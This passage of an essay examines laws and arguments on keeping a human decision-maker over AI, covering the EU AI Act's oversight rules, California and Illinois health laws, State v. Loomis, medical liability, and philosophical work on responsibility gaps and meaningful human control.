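The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, began consulting on guidance in March 2026. It describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. According to a summary for employers published by Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so many may fall short of this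 requirement.

### Designing AI so that people can oversee it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as systems that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. In the European Commission's current text, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output and stop the system. They must also be free to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any case. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

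These rules generally don't require a person to approve each decision. A benefits agency could let software decide routine claims while trained staff monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong, if data protection law allows it. The exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

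Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The analysis also argues that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether a radiologist has two minutes or ten for each scan. An inspector can check that the warning is there but can hardly measure whether the radiologist stayed aware of the bias.

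Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, the mistake of rejecting good advice from an AI. In several of the trials with doctors, under-reliance caused far more errors than over-reliance did. An overseer who rejects half of an AI's good advice is still using her power to override it as Article 14 allows. The duty to help her interpret the output correctly might reduce such errors, but the Act contains no specific duty to make her aware of them.

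These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them:

| Type of high-risk AI | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit, hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

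Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. So Article 14 can't yet explain why a European hospital keeps a doctor in charge, although a hospital buying software it will use for ten years may already be planning for it.

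### Decisions reserved to professionals

Other laws require a member of a particular profession to decide. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on the ground that they are not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that judgment, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.

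The law does not stop software from approving treatment, which reflects who is harmed by a mistake. If an AI wrongly approves a knee operation, the insurer loses money and the patient may have an operation she didn't need, though her own doctor recommended it. If the AI wrongly refuses, she may go without treatment and have to dispute the decision with an insurer that saves money by refusing.

Requiring a doctor to review each refusal responds to a real problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. A rule requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing, because doctors were already signing. California's law is stronger because it lists what the doctor must consider, but enforcing it still depends on finding out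 what the doctor read. Medicare's WISeR pilot faces the same difficulty.

In August 2025, Illinois went further and restricted the use of AI in therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes, though the latter require the client's written consent if the session is recorded. They may not let AI conduct therapy with clients, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

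The Illinois law prohibits an AI system from treating clients by itself, however accurate it is. The law is less clear about general-purpose chatbots, which may respond to someone describing her depression much as a product sold as therapy would. In the same year, Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI and restricted how companies use what people tell them.

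American law also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor involved. A 2016 federal law exempts some software for advising health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice, so that she need not rely primarily on the software. A company with a program that recommends drugs can therefore avoid a costly review by selling it as advice for doctors, even if it believes the program would do better alone. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

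### Judges and risk scores

Restrictions on automated justice are older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated profiling of their personality. Hardly any experiments had shown judges outperforming algorithms by then, so the law could not have been a response to such evidence.

More recent rules similarly reserve decisions for people. The introduction to the EU AI Act states that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". That passage guides how courts read the Act but does not itself create a ban. China's Supreme People's Court told courts in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. A 2025 Virginia law requires a person to make bail, sentencing and parole decisions but allows AI recommendations.

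The best-known American ruling on how far a judge may rely on an algorithm is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, in a case that arose from a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

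Loomis argued that the score violated his right to an individualized sentence because it described how people like him behave. He also argued that he could not challenge a secret formula. The court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check the answers and records used to calculate the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must include a warning to the judge about its weaknesses, including evidence that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

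These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who decides that someone can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send them to prison, so a score that influences the judgment about supervision also influences who goes to prison. A judge who has seen a high score can always find other reasons for the sentence in a long criminal record. The court accepted that the company could keep its formula secret, unlike the CJEU in its later rulings on credit scores.

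### When a doctor follows or rejects the AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused the harm, so a wrong decision is not enough by itself. In England, a doctor can defend herself by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, as long as that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. Many American courts also give great weight to accepted practice.

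Suppose that doctors usually treat a certain infection with one drug, and an AI advises on a particular patient. If the treatment harms her, the doctor's position would generally be as follows:

| AI's advice | Doctor gives | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| usual drug | usual drug | well protected |
| usual drug | another drug | exposed, with the AI's advice as evidence against her |
| another drug | another drug | exposed unless she can justify it for this patient |
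| another drug | usual drug | well protected, even if the AI was right |

A doctor runs the least legal risk when she gives the treatment she would have given without AI. If the AI is better than accepted practice, the law protects her when she ignores advice that would have helped. Mock jurors were more forgiving than this analysis predicts of doctors who accepted unusual advice, but a judge may dismiss a case before it reaches a jury.

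Accepted practice can also change. If most hospitals come to use AI to check head scans for bleeding, a hospital that doesn't may have to explain why. Courts have occasionally required more than accepted practice. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a pressure test that would have revealed glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, but the court considered the test so cheap and harmless that not giving it was negligent. Most courts have not followed that ruling, but a lawyer could make the same argument about a cheap, accurate AI that a doctor chose not to consult.

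Courts have decided few cases about doctors and medical AI, so a hospital's lawyers must guess how judges will apply these principles. A hospital that can't predict the result may keep a doctor in charge simply because the law on doctors is familiar.

### When no doctor is involved

If an AI decides alone, a patient who is harmed may have no doctor to sue. The patient could sue the clinic for negligence in choosing or using the system, or the company that designed it for negligence in the design. The patient could also sue under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless.

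American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new EU directive explicitly includes software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products sold after that date. Under the directive, an injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the person shows that they are likely.

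Software can make a mistake without being defective, though. If screening software misses a patient's diabetic eye disease, she could lose her sight even though the product worked as well as the company had promised. She might then have no claim against the company, and the clinic could reply that it had used an authorized test correctly. A patient would often be in the same position if a careful specialist had missed the disease. Replacing the doctor with software therefore changes what a patient must prove and against whom, but it does not always take away a remedy she would otherwise have had.

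Companies can also accept responsibility in advance, as Doctronic did in its agreement with Utah, so a doctor is not the only possible defendant. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance.

Since January 2026, California law has barred people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves in court by claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm". That defence might have left victims without anyone to blame. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen what happened or that someone else was at fault. A patient suing a clinic, for example, must still show that the clinic or another defendant is legally responsible.

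### Permission to act alone

Some governments are removing legal barriers to autonomous AI. American federal law requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law" for many drugs, which in practice has meant a person. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a practitioner if the state authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

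Utah waived state rules for the Doctronic and Nolla Health pilots without waiting for federal legislation. A waiver is easier to reverse than a statute, and the state can collect evidence before deciding whether to change the law permanently. But a waiver applies only in Utah, and the state can't waive federal drug law.

The law is one reason institutions avoid autonomous AI. An Illinois clinic can't let a chatbot treat its clients, however well the chatbot performs. But there is already a legal way to automate many other decisions. American regulators allow autonomous eye screening, and Article 22 of the GDPR permits automated decisions with a person's explicit consent. A hospital that still has a doctor check every result may be worried about liability, doubt the software or want to keep its patients' trust, and the text of the law can't show which of these matters most.

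A law that requires a human decision-maker does not show that people decide better. The CJEU explained Article 22 as protection against risks to people's rights, including discrimination, and did not compare the accuracy of loan officers with that of credit scores. Legislators may also want to protect a profession's income, not only its patients, even if the statute does not mention income.

Utah's waivers could provide better evidence about how much the law matters. If companies kept physicians involved after the state stopped requiring it, they would have to have reasons other than the law. But the state has so far required physician review in each pilot, so the companies have not had that choice.

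## Arguments for and against leaving the decision with a person

Legislators who reserve decisions for people seldom explain why a person should decide even when an AI would make fewer mistakes, but philosophers, lawyers and doctors have tried to. Their arguments matter most in such cases, because if the person were more accurate, that alone would be reason enough to let them decide.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

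Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. Control requires knowing how the machine will behave. Nobody knows this about a machine that learns from examples and keeps learning in use, so when it does harm, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a program that checks biopsy samples for lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Its makers have set it to err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. A healthy man might sell his farm to pay for treatment after a false alarm, even though the programmer did the best anyone could and the clinic used the program as intended.

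A doctor could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this obvious remedy as trivial, because the program is meant for places that have no such doctor, and a clinic that had one wouldn't need the program. That is true of a remote village, but a city hospital might use AI because it is faster or more accurate than the pathologists it already employs.

Even there, a doctor's check closes the gap only if she knows enough to judge the AI's answer. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (2025), note that responsibility requires both knowledge and control. A doctor who makes the final diagnosis may not fully have either, because she may be unable to find out why the AI's answer differs from hers, and she had no say over the data its developers used. Ammeling and colleagues were thinking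 mainly of software that classifies images and can't explain its answers. Doctors can now ask a language model to explain its answer, though a convincing explanation may not help them tell whether the answer is right.

The best reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a risk they knowingly accept. He thought statistics didn't help, because knowing that 97% of elevators run well doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. But a clinic that uses the eye-screening software from the 2018 trial knows that the software will miss about 30 patients in 1,000. The clinic can't predict which patients, but it can be responsible for accepting that rate and for telling patients to come back in a year. Most authorised medical AI also doesn't keep learning while in use, so the clinic can test the same program that its patients will get.

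### Whether compensation fills the gap

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) draws on a European Commission report that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap. After an accident, there may be nobody to pay for the harm, nobody to blame or nobody to account for it in public. Suppose eye-screening software wrongly clears a woman who then loses her sight, and the maker pays her $1 million without admitting anything. She can afford help at home, but she doesn't know what went wrong or whether the next patient is any safer. She could learn both from a public inquiry, even if it paid her nothing.

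Compensation therefore pays for the harm but does not fill the whole gap, and how much is left depends on whether anyone acted wrongly. If the company knew that its software failed on patients with cataracts and hid this, a payment lets the people responsible avoid the blame they deserve. If everyone took proper care, there may be no one to blame, just as when a careful specialist misses the disease. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher reports, thinks there is then no gap, because it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Matthias also accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society shares their cost through insurance and taxes, but he worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common.

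A human approver would give the blind woman someone to blame. But if the approver couldn't have spotted the disease either, blaming them would be unfair, and the gap in responsibility would remain.

### Control without approving each case

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the kind of control that makes it fair to hold a person responsible. They began with autonomous weapons but intend their account to apply more widely. It sets two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

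Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and would still do so if the facts were different. For example, a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a program might recognise pneumonia by the label of the portable X-ray machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. It could be right 95% of the time at that hospital without tracking pneumonia.

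Tracing requires at least one person who helped design or use the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose an engineer knows that the eye software is unreliable after cataract surgery but assumes that the clinic will deal with it. The clinic's manager knows that she is answerable for the software but believes that it works for everyone. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so the system fails the tracing condition.

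On this account, a human in the loop is not enough for control, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Approving each case isn't always necessary either. A clinic could keep control of the eye software by using it only on the kind of patients for whom it has been reliable, and by having a director who knows its error rate and can switch it off.

A system can meet the conditions and still be used wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control of it. People may also disagree about whose reasons a system should follow. An insurer's AI, for example, might respond very accurately to the insurer's interest in refusing expensive claims. But if the account is broadly right, the demand for accountability is a reason to have someone who can answer for the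 system, but only sometimes a reason to have someone approve each decision.

### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher thinks that people should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. Some choices are tragic because someone must sacrifice one serious obligation to meet another. He imagines a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. If she takes responsibility, she may feel guilty for years, and others may blame her for a death that she could have avoided only by letting the other patient die. If a colleague decides for her, the colleague carries the guilt instead, whereas a machine would feel none. Danaher concludes that it can be right to let a machine make such a choice and to accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

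He limits this to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable. He also warns that people who hand over too many hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If hospital managers let a program divide their budget between cancer treatment and mental health care, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows, so two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field aren't responsible for where he draws the line.

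But the farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons, whereas Danaher is willing to accept a machine that doesn't explain how it weighs values. That might spare the doctor some guilt, but the dead patient's family would get no explanation. He recognises that institutions could also use machines to hide their own choices, and proposes open deliberation beforehand and insurance funds for people who suffer unexpected harm.

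Danaher's requirement of reliability is also hard to meet, because a tragic choice has no right answer to test the machine against. A hospital could test whether a program follows a rule, such as saving the patient likely to live longer, but people would have to choose that rule and could be held responsible for it. The hospital could also draw lots without AI, and Danaher accepts that this is sometimes the right method.

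### A hearing and attention to the individual case

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) makes the classic legal argument on behalf of the people affected. Before a government takes away someone's benefits or liberty, it must tell them why and let them respond. Automated systems often made this impossible, because the rules were hidden in code and officials treated the output as final. Agencies that automate therefore have to restore these protections. In Colorado, programmers had entered hundreds of incorrect rules into the public benefits system, so some women with breast or cervical cancer were refused health coverage under income limits that no law had authorised.

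A hearing could have helped these women if the official had checked the law as well as the computer's output. Citron proposed that hearing officers should have to explain in detail why they relied on an automated decision. She also advised against automating policies that call for discretion. But where a policy consists of clear rules, her argument requires that people have a fair chance to challenge the decision, not that a person approve every case in advance.

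Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that individual justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and that only human judgment can meaningfully do this. Suppose two prisoners of the same age and with the same criminal record apply for parole, and one has spent two years caring for a dying cellmate. A score based on age and record would be the same for both, but a parole board could give weight to the care even if it had never seen such a case.

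The example is a good objection to a simple score, but a language model could find the same fact in the file. People also generalise, for instance when a board member trusts a prisoner because he reminds her of others who did well. Binns's claim is more convincing if individual justice includes having another person listen and be open to persuasion. A model can't provide that, however many facts it finds, and a board that spends one minute on each file doesn't provide it either.

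Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related reply to the argument from accuracy. They argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on measurable data can change the decision itself. For example, a university that wants to know whether an applicant would flourish there may end up asking only what grades she would get. But they also accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly. Their argument therefore supports having a person make the whole decision more than it supports having a person approve an algorithm's score.

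The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examined the possible justifications for such a right and found each inadequate. Accuracy can't justify it where machines are more accurate. The need for reasons can't easily justify it either, because people don't always give their real reasons, as the war crimes experiment with judges suggested.

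Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine. In an essay for Psyche, an online magazine, he warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. Suppose an algorithm grades 10,000 students and marks 500 of them too low. A thousand students, mostly from wealthy families, appeal, but only 50 of them have a wrong grade. If the reviewers correct 40 of those 50 grades and wrongly raise 95 of the other 950, there are 55 more wrong grades than before. The 450 students who were marked too low but didn't appeal keep their wrong grades. Huq therefore wants reviews to examine how well the whole system performs and whether it can be improved.

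This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but calibration by itself guarantees an individual very little. If 20% of all defendants miss their court dates, a tool that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores everything about them. Huq would presumably demand a better tool. But even a good one will be wrong about some people, and a defendant whose file contains someone else's conviction needs a way to have it corrected before she goes to jail.

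### How far values extend into diagnosis

The doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that choosing treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. There is often no single correct choice, and someone must be accountable for the one made. An AI can't be, since it has nothing to lose, so they conclude that this responsibility stays with the doctor however accurate AI becomes.

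An AI could perfectly estimate a patient's risks with and without a drug and still not settle whether he should take it. Suppose a blood thinner would lower a man's risk of a stroke this year from 4% to 2% but raise his risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. He may want the drug if he watched his father live for ten years after a disabling stroke, but he may not if he works on roofs and sometimes falls.

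The same reasoning applies to parts of diagnosis. If an AI puts the chance that a lump is cancer at 3%, someone still has to decide whether that justifies a biopsy, and a frail woman of 90 may answer differently from a healthy woman of 40. If the software reports only "suspicious" or "clear", its developers have already made this choice by deciding how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found. Some treatment decisions, though, have right answers. If a patient is severely allergic to penicillin and another antibiotic works equally well, there is no conflict of values to resolve. So the argument applies to any step in diagnosis or treatment that depends on what the patient wants.

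The values that matter in these cases are mainly the patient's. A doctor can misjudge them, so the argument supports the patient's right to choose more than the doctor's. Parsons and Rodman do want doctors to work through hard choices with their patients. They also think a doctor who knows she will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently.

Having something to lose can also make a doctor decide worse. The mock-juror experiments suggest that she may choose what is easiest to defend in court, even if something else would suit the patient better.

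Parsons and Rodman also say that a doctor's responsibility is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". By that test, a hospital that gives a doctor a minute to approve each of the AI's treatment plans does not preserve the responsibility they want to keep, even though she still signs each plan.

### Oversight that people can't perform

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Because a person appears to be in charge, governments can adopt flawed algorithms that the public might otherwise reject. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and companies avoid accountability.

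One of Green's cases is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to see a secret risk score partly because the judges kept their discretion. In another, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to security footage. The match was supposed to be only a lead for officers to investigate, and the police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. His criticism was fair, but it drew attention away from whether the police should have been using the software.

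Lack of time is part of the problem. Hindi (2025) quotes Green, in the University of Michigan news item *Green*, as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". But the child-protection studies in Allegheny County and Colorado count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Their results fit Green's demand that an agency show evidence that its particular form of oversight works before relying on it. The Colorado county could have offered its trial as evidence, but a rule telling staff to "use their judgment" would not be enough.

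A person who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. The technology keeps its reputation because the person nearest to it takes the blame.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left in the cooling tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. Much less attention went to the managers, who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, or to the control room's designers, who had left the operators without the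 information they needed.

The operators made the accident worse, and the plant might have recovered on its own if they had left the pumps alone. The case is therefore evidence against both letting badly informed people overrule a machine and putting all the blame on them. If a hospital requires a radiologist to approve an AI's readings but gives her only 20 seconds for each, she may wrongly overrule the AI, and she may also take all the blame for mistakes.

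Matthias feared that nobody could fairly be blamed, and Elish's term "crumple zone" describes people who are blamed anyway. An institution that adds a human approver so that someone will be responsible may end up blaming that person unfairly. It could avoid this by giving the radiologist enough time and information to have real control, so that it would be fair to hold her responsible. But it would have to pay for that time, and she might still be less accurate than the AI.

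### The price in errors

On average across the ten datasets used earlier to explain the shortfall, AI alone was right in 77% of cases and assisted people in 73.5%. If a hospital made 100,000 decisions at those rates, giving people the final say would add a net 3,500 or so errors. People would correct about 10,400 decisions that the AI had wrong, but get wrong about 13,900 that it had right. Choosing who has the final say therefore also means choosing which of these two groups of patients gets the right decision.

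In diagnosing pneumonia, the wish to have someone to blame can't justify the extra wrong diagnoses. A patient choosing in advance would have to accept a 26.5% risk of a wrong diagnosis instead of 23% so that a doctor would be responsible for any error. Few would agree to that, especially if the hospital or the AI's maker could compensate them and explain the error even when no doctor had approved the diagnosis.

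The argument for a hearing is stronger, because being heard can matter to someone even if it doesn't change the result. Human decisions could also be limited to people who ask for them. If 5% of people did and the accuracy gap was the same for them, the number of extra errors would fall from 3,500 to 175. For parking fines, a city might reasonably accept even all 3,500 to give every driver a human decision, but 3,500 extra missed or mistaken diagnoses would be much harder to accept. Where decisions have right answers and the AI is more accurate, human approval therefore does the most harm in the high-stakes cases where institutions are most determined to keep it.

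The figure also gives every error equal weight. If the AI errors that people correct are on average more than about a third worse than the errors they introduce, the 10,400 corrections prevent more harm than the 13,900 new errors cause. This might be true in a hospital whose radiologists reliably catch brain haemorrhages that the AI misses.

Errors may also fall unequally. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 patients belong to a minority on whose data the developers hardly trained the AI. In this invented example, the AI is wrong about 32% of them and 22% of everyone else, while assisted doctors are wrong about 26.5% of both groups:

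| Patients | Errors by AI alone | Errors with a human final say | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90,000) | 19,800 | 23,850 | +4,050 |
| Minority (10,000) | 3,200 | 2,650 | −550 |
| Everyone | 23,000 | 26,500 | +3,500 |

Someone who cares only about the total number of errors would let the AI decide. Someone who gives priority to people who already get worse care might keep the doctors, even though this would cause about seven extra errors in the majority for each one avoided in the minority. Having the AI decide only for the majority would give the lowest total, 22,450, but sorting patients by ethnicity is objectionable in itself and often illegal. The hospital could instead send doctors the kinds of image on which the AI does badly, whoever the patient is, while the developers improve the AI. Decisions made without AI can also be the more unequal ones, as they were when the Colorado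 child-protection teams worked without a score.

Some decisions, such as whether to withdraw a ventilator, have no reference answer, so we can't measure how much worse they are when a person makes them. The argument from values for leaving the decision with a person is strongest in these cases. But if the AI is better than the doctors at forecasting whether a patient will wake, the family should hear its forecast, even though the AI has no right to make the decision.

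### Accountability without approval of each case

An institution can answer for an AI's decisions in several ways without having a person approve each one:

| Arrangement | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | error rates, overall and by group | too late for most people affected |
| Appeals | corrections and reasons for individuals | little help to people who don't complain |
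| An answerable official | someone to explain, change or stop the system | she can hide problems unless outsiders can check |
| A compensation fund | money without having to prove fault | no explanation or improvement |

Suppose a hospital lets the AI make all 100,000 decisions and specialists recheck a random 1%. They would find about 230 of the 23,000 errors, so the audit would directly help few patients. But the hospital could estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to notice if the AI got much worse. The sample would include only about 100 patients from the minority of 10,000, so the estimate for them could be off by 9 points. To find out whether the AI serves them worse, the hospital would have to recheck a larger share of their cases.

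Audits and appeals make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An appeal can prevent the harm from a mistake in a person's file, if she hears about the decision in time. Audits can find mistakes that nobody complained about, such as the wrong grades of the 450 students who didn't appeal. Neither achieves much unless someone has the power and the duty to act on the findings.

Green would place that duty on institutions, starting before the algorithm is in use. An agency would first have to justify using it and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then need a democratic way to review and approve these justifications. This fits the tracing condition well, because officials who have had to defend an algorithm in public should understand what it can do and that they will have to answer for it.

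Institutions can fail at this too, as the Australian government did when it ran Robodebt for years despite the legal advice its officials had received. An official is answerable in practice only if someone outside her organisation, such as a court or an independent auditor, can see the records and make her stop.

These arrangements suit decisions that an institution can correct later or that carry a small, known risk of serious harm, such as eye screening with a yearly retest. They are not enough where a decision is irreversible and depends on values. After a hospital withdraws a ventilator, an appeal is useless, and an auditor has no right answer to compare the decision with. In such cases, the people who know what the patient wanted need to take part before anyone acts. Auditors could still check the AI's forecasts for patients whose treatment continued, though those patients may differ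 from the ones whose families chose to stop it.
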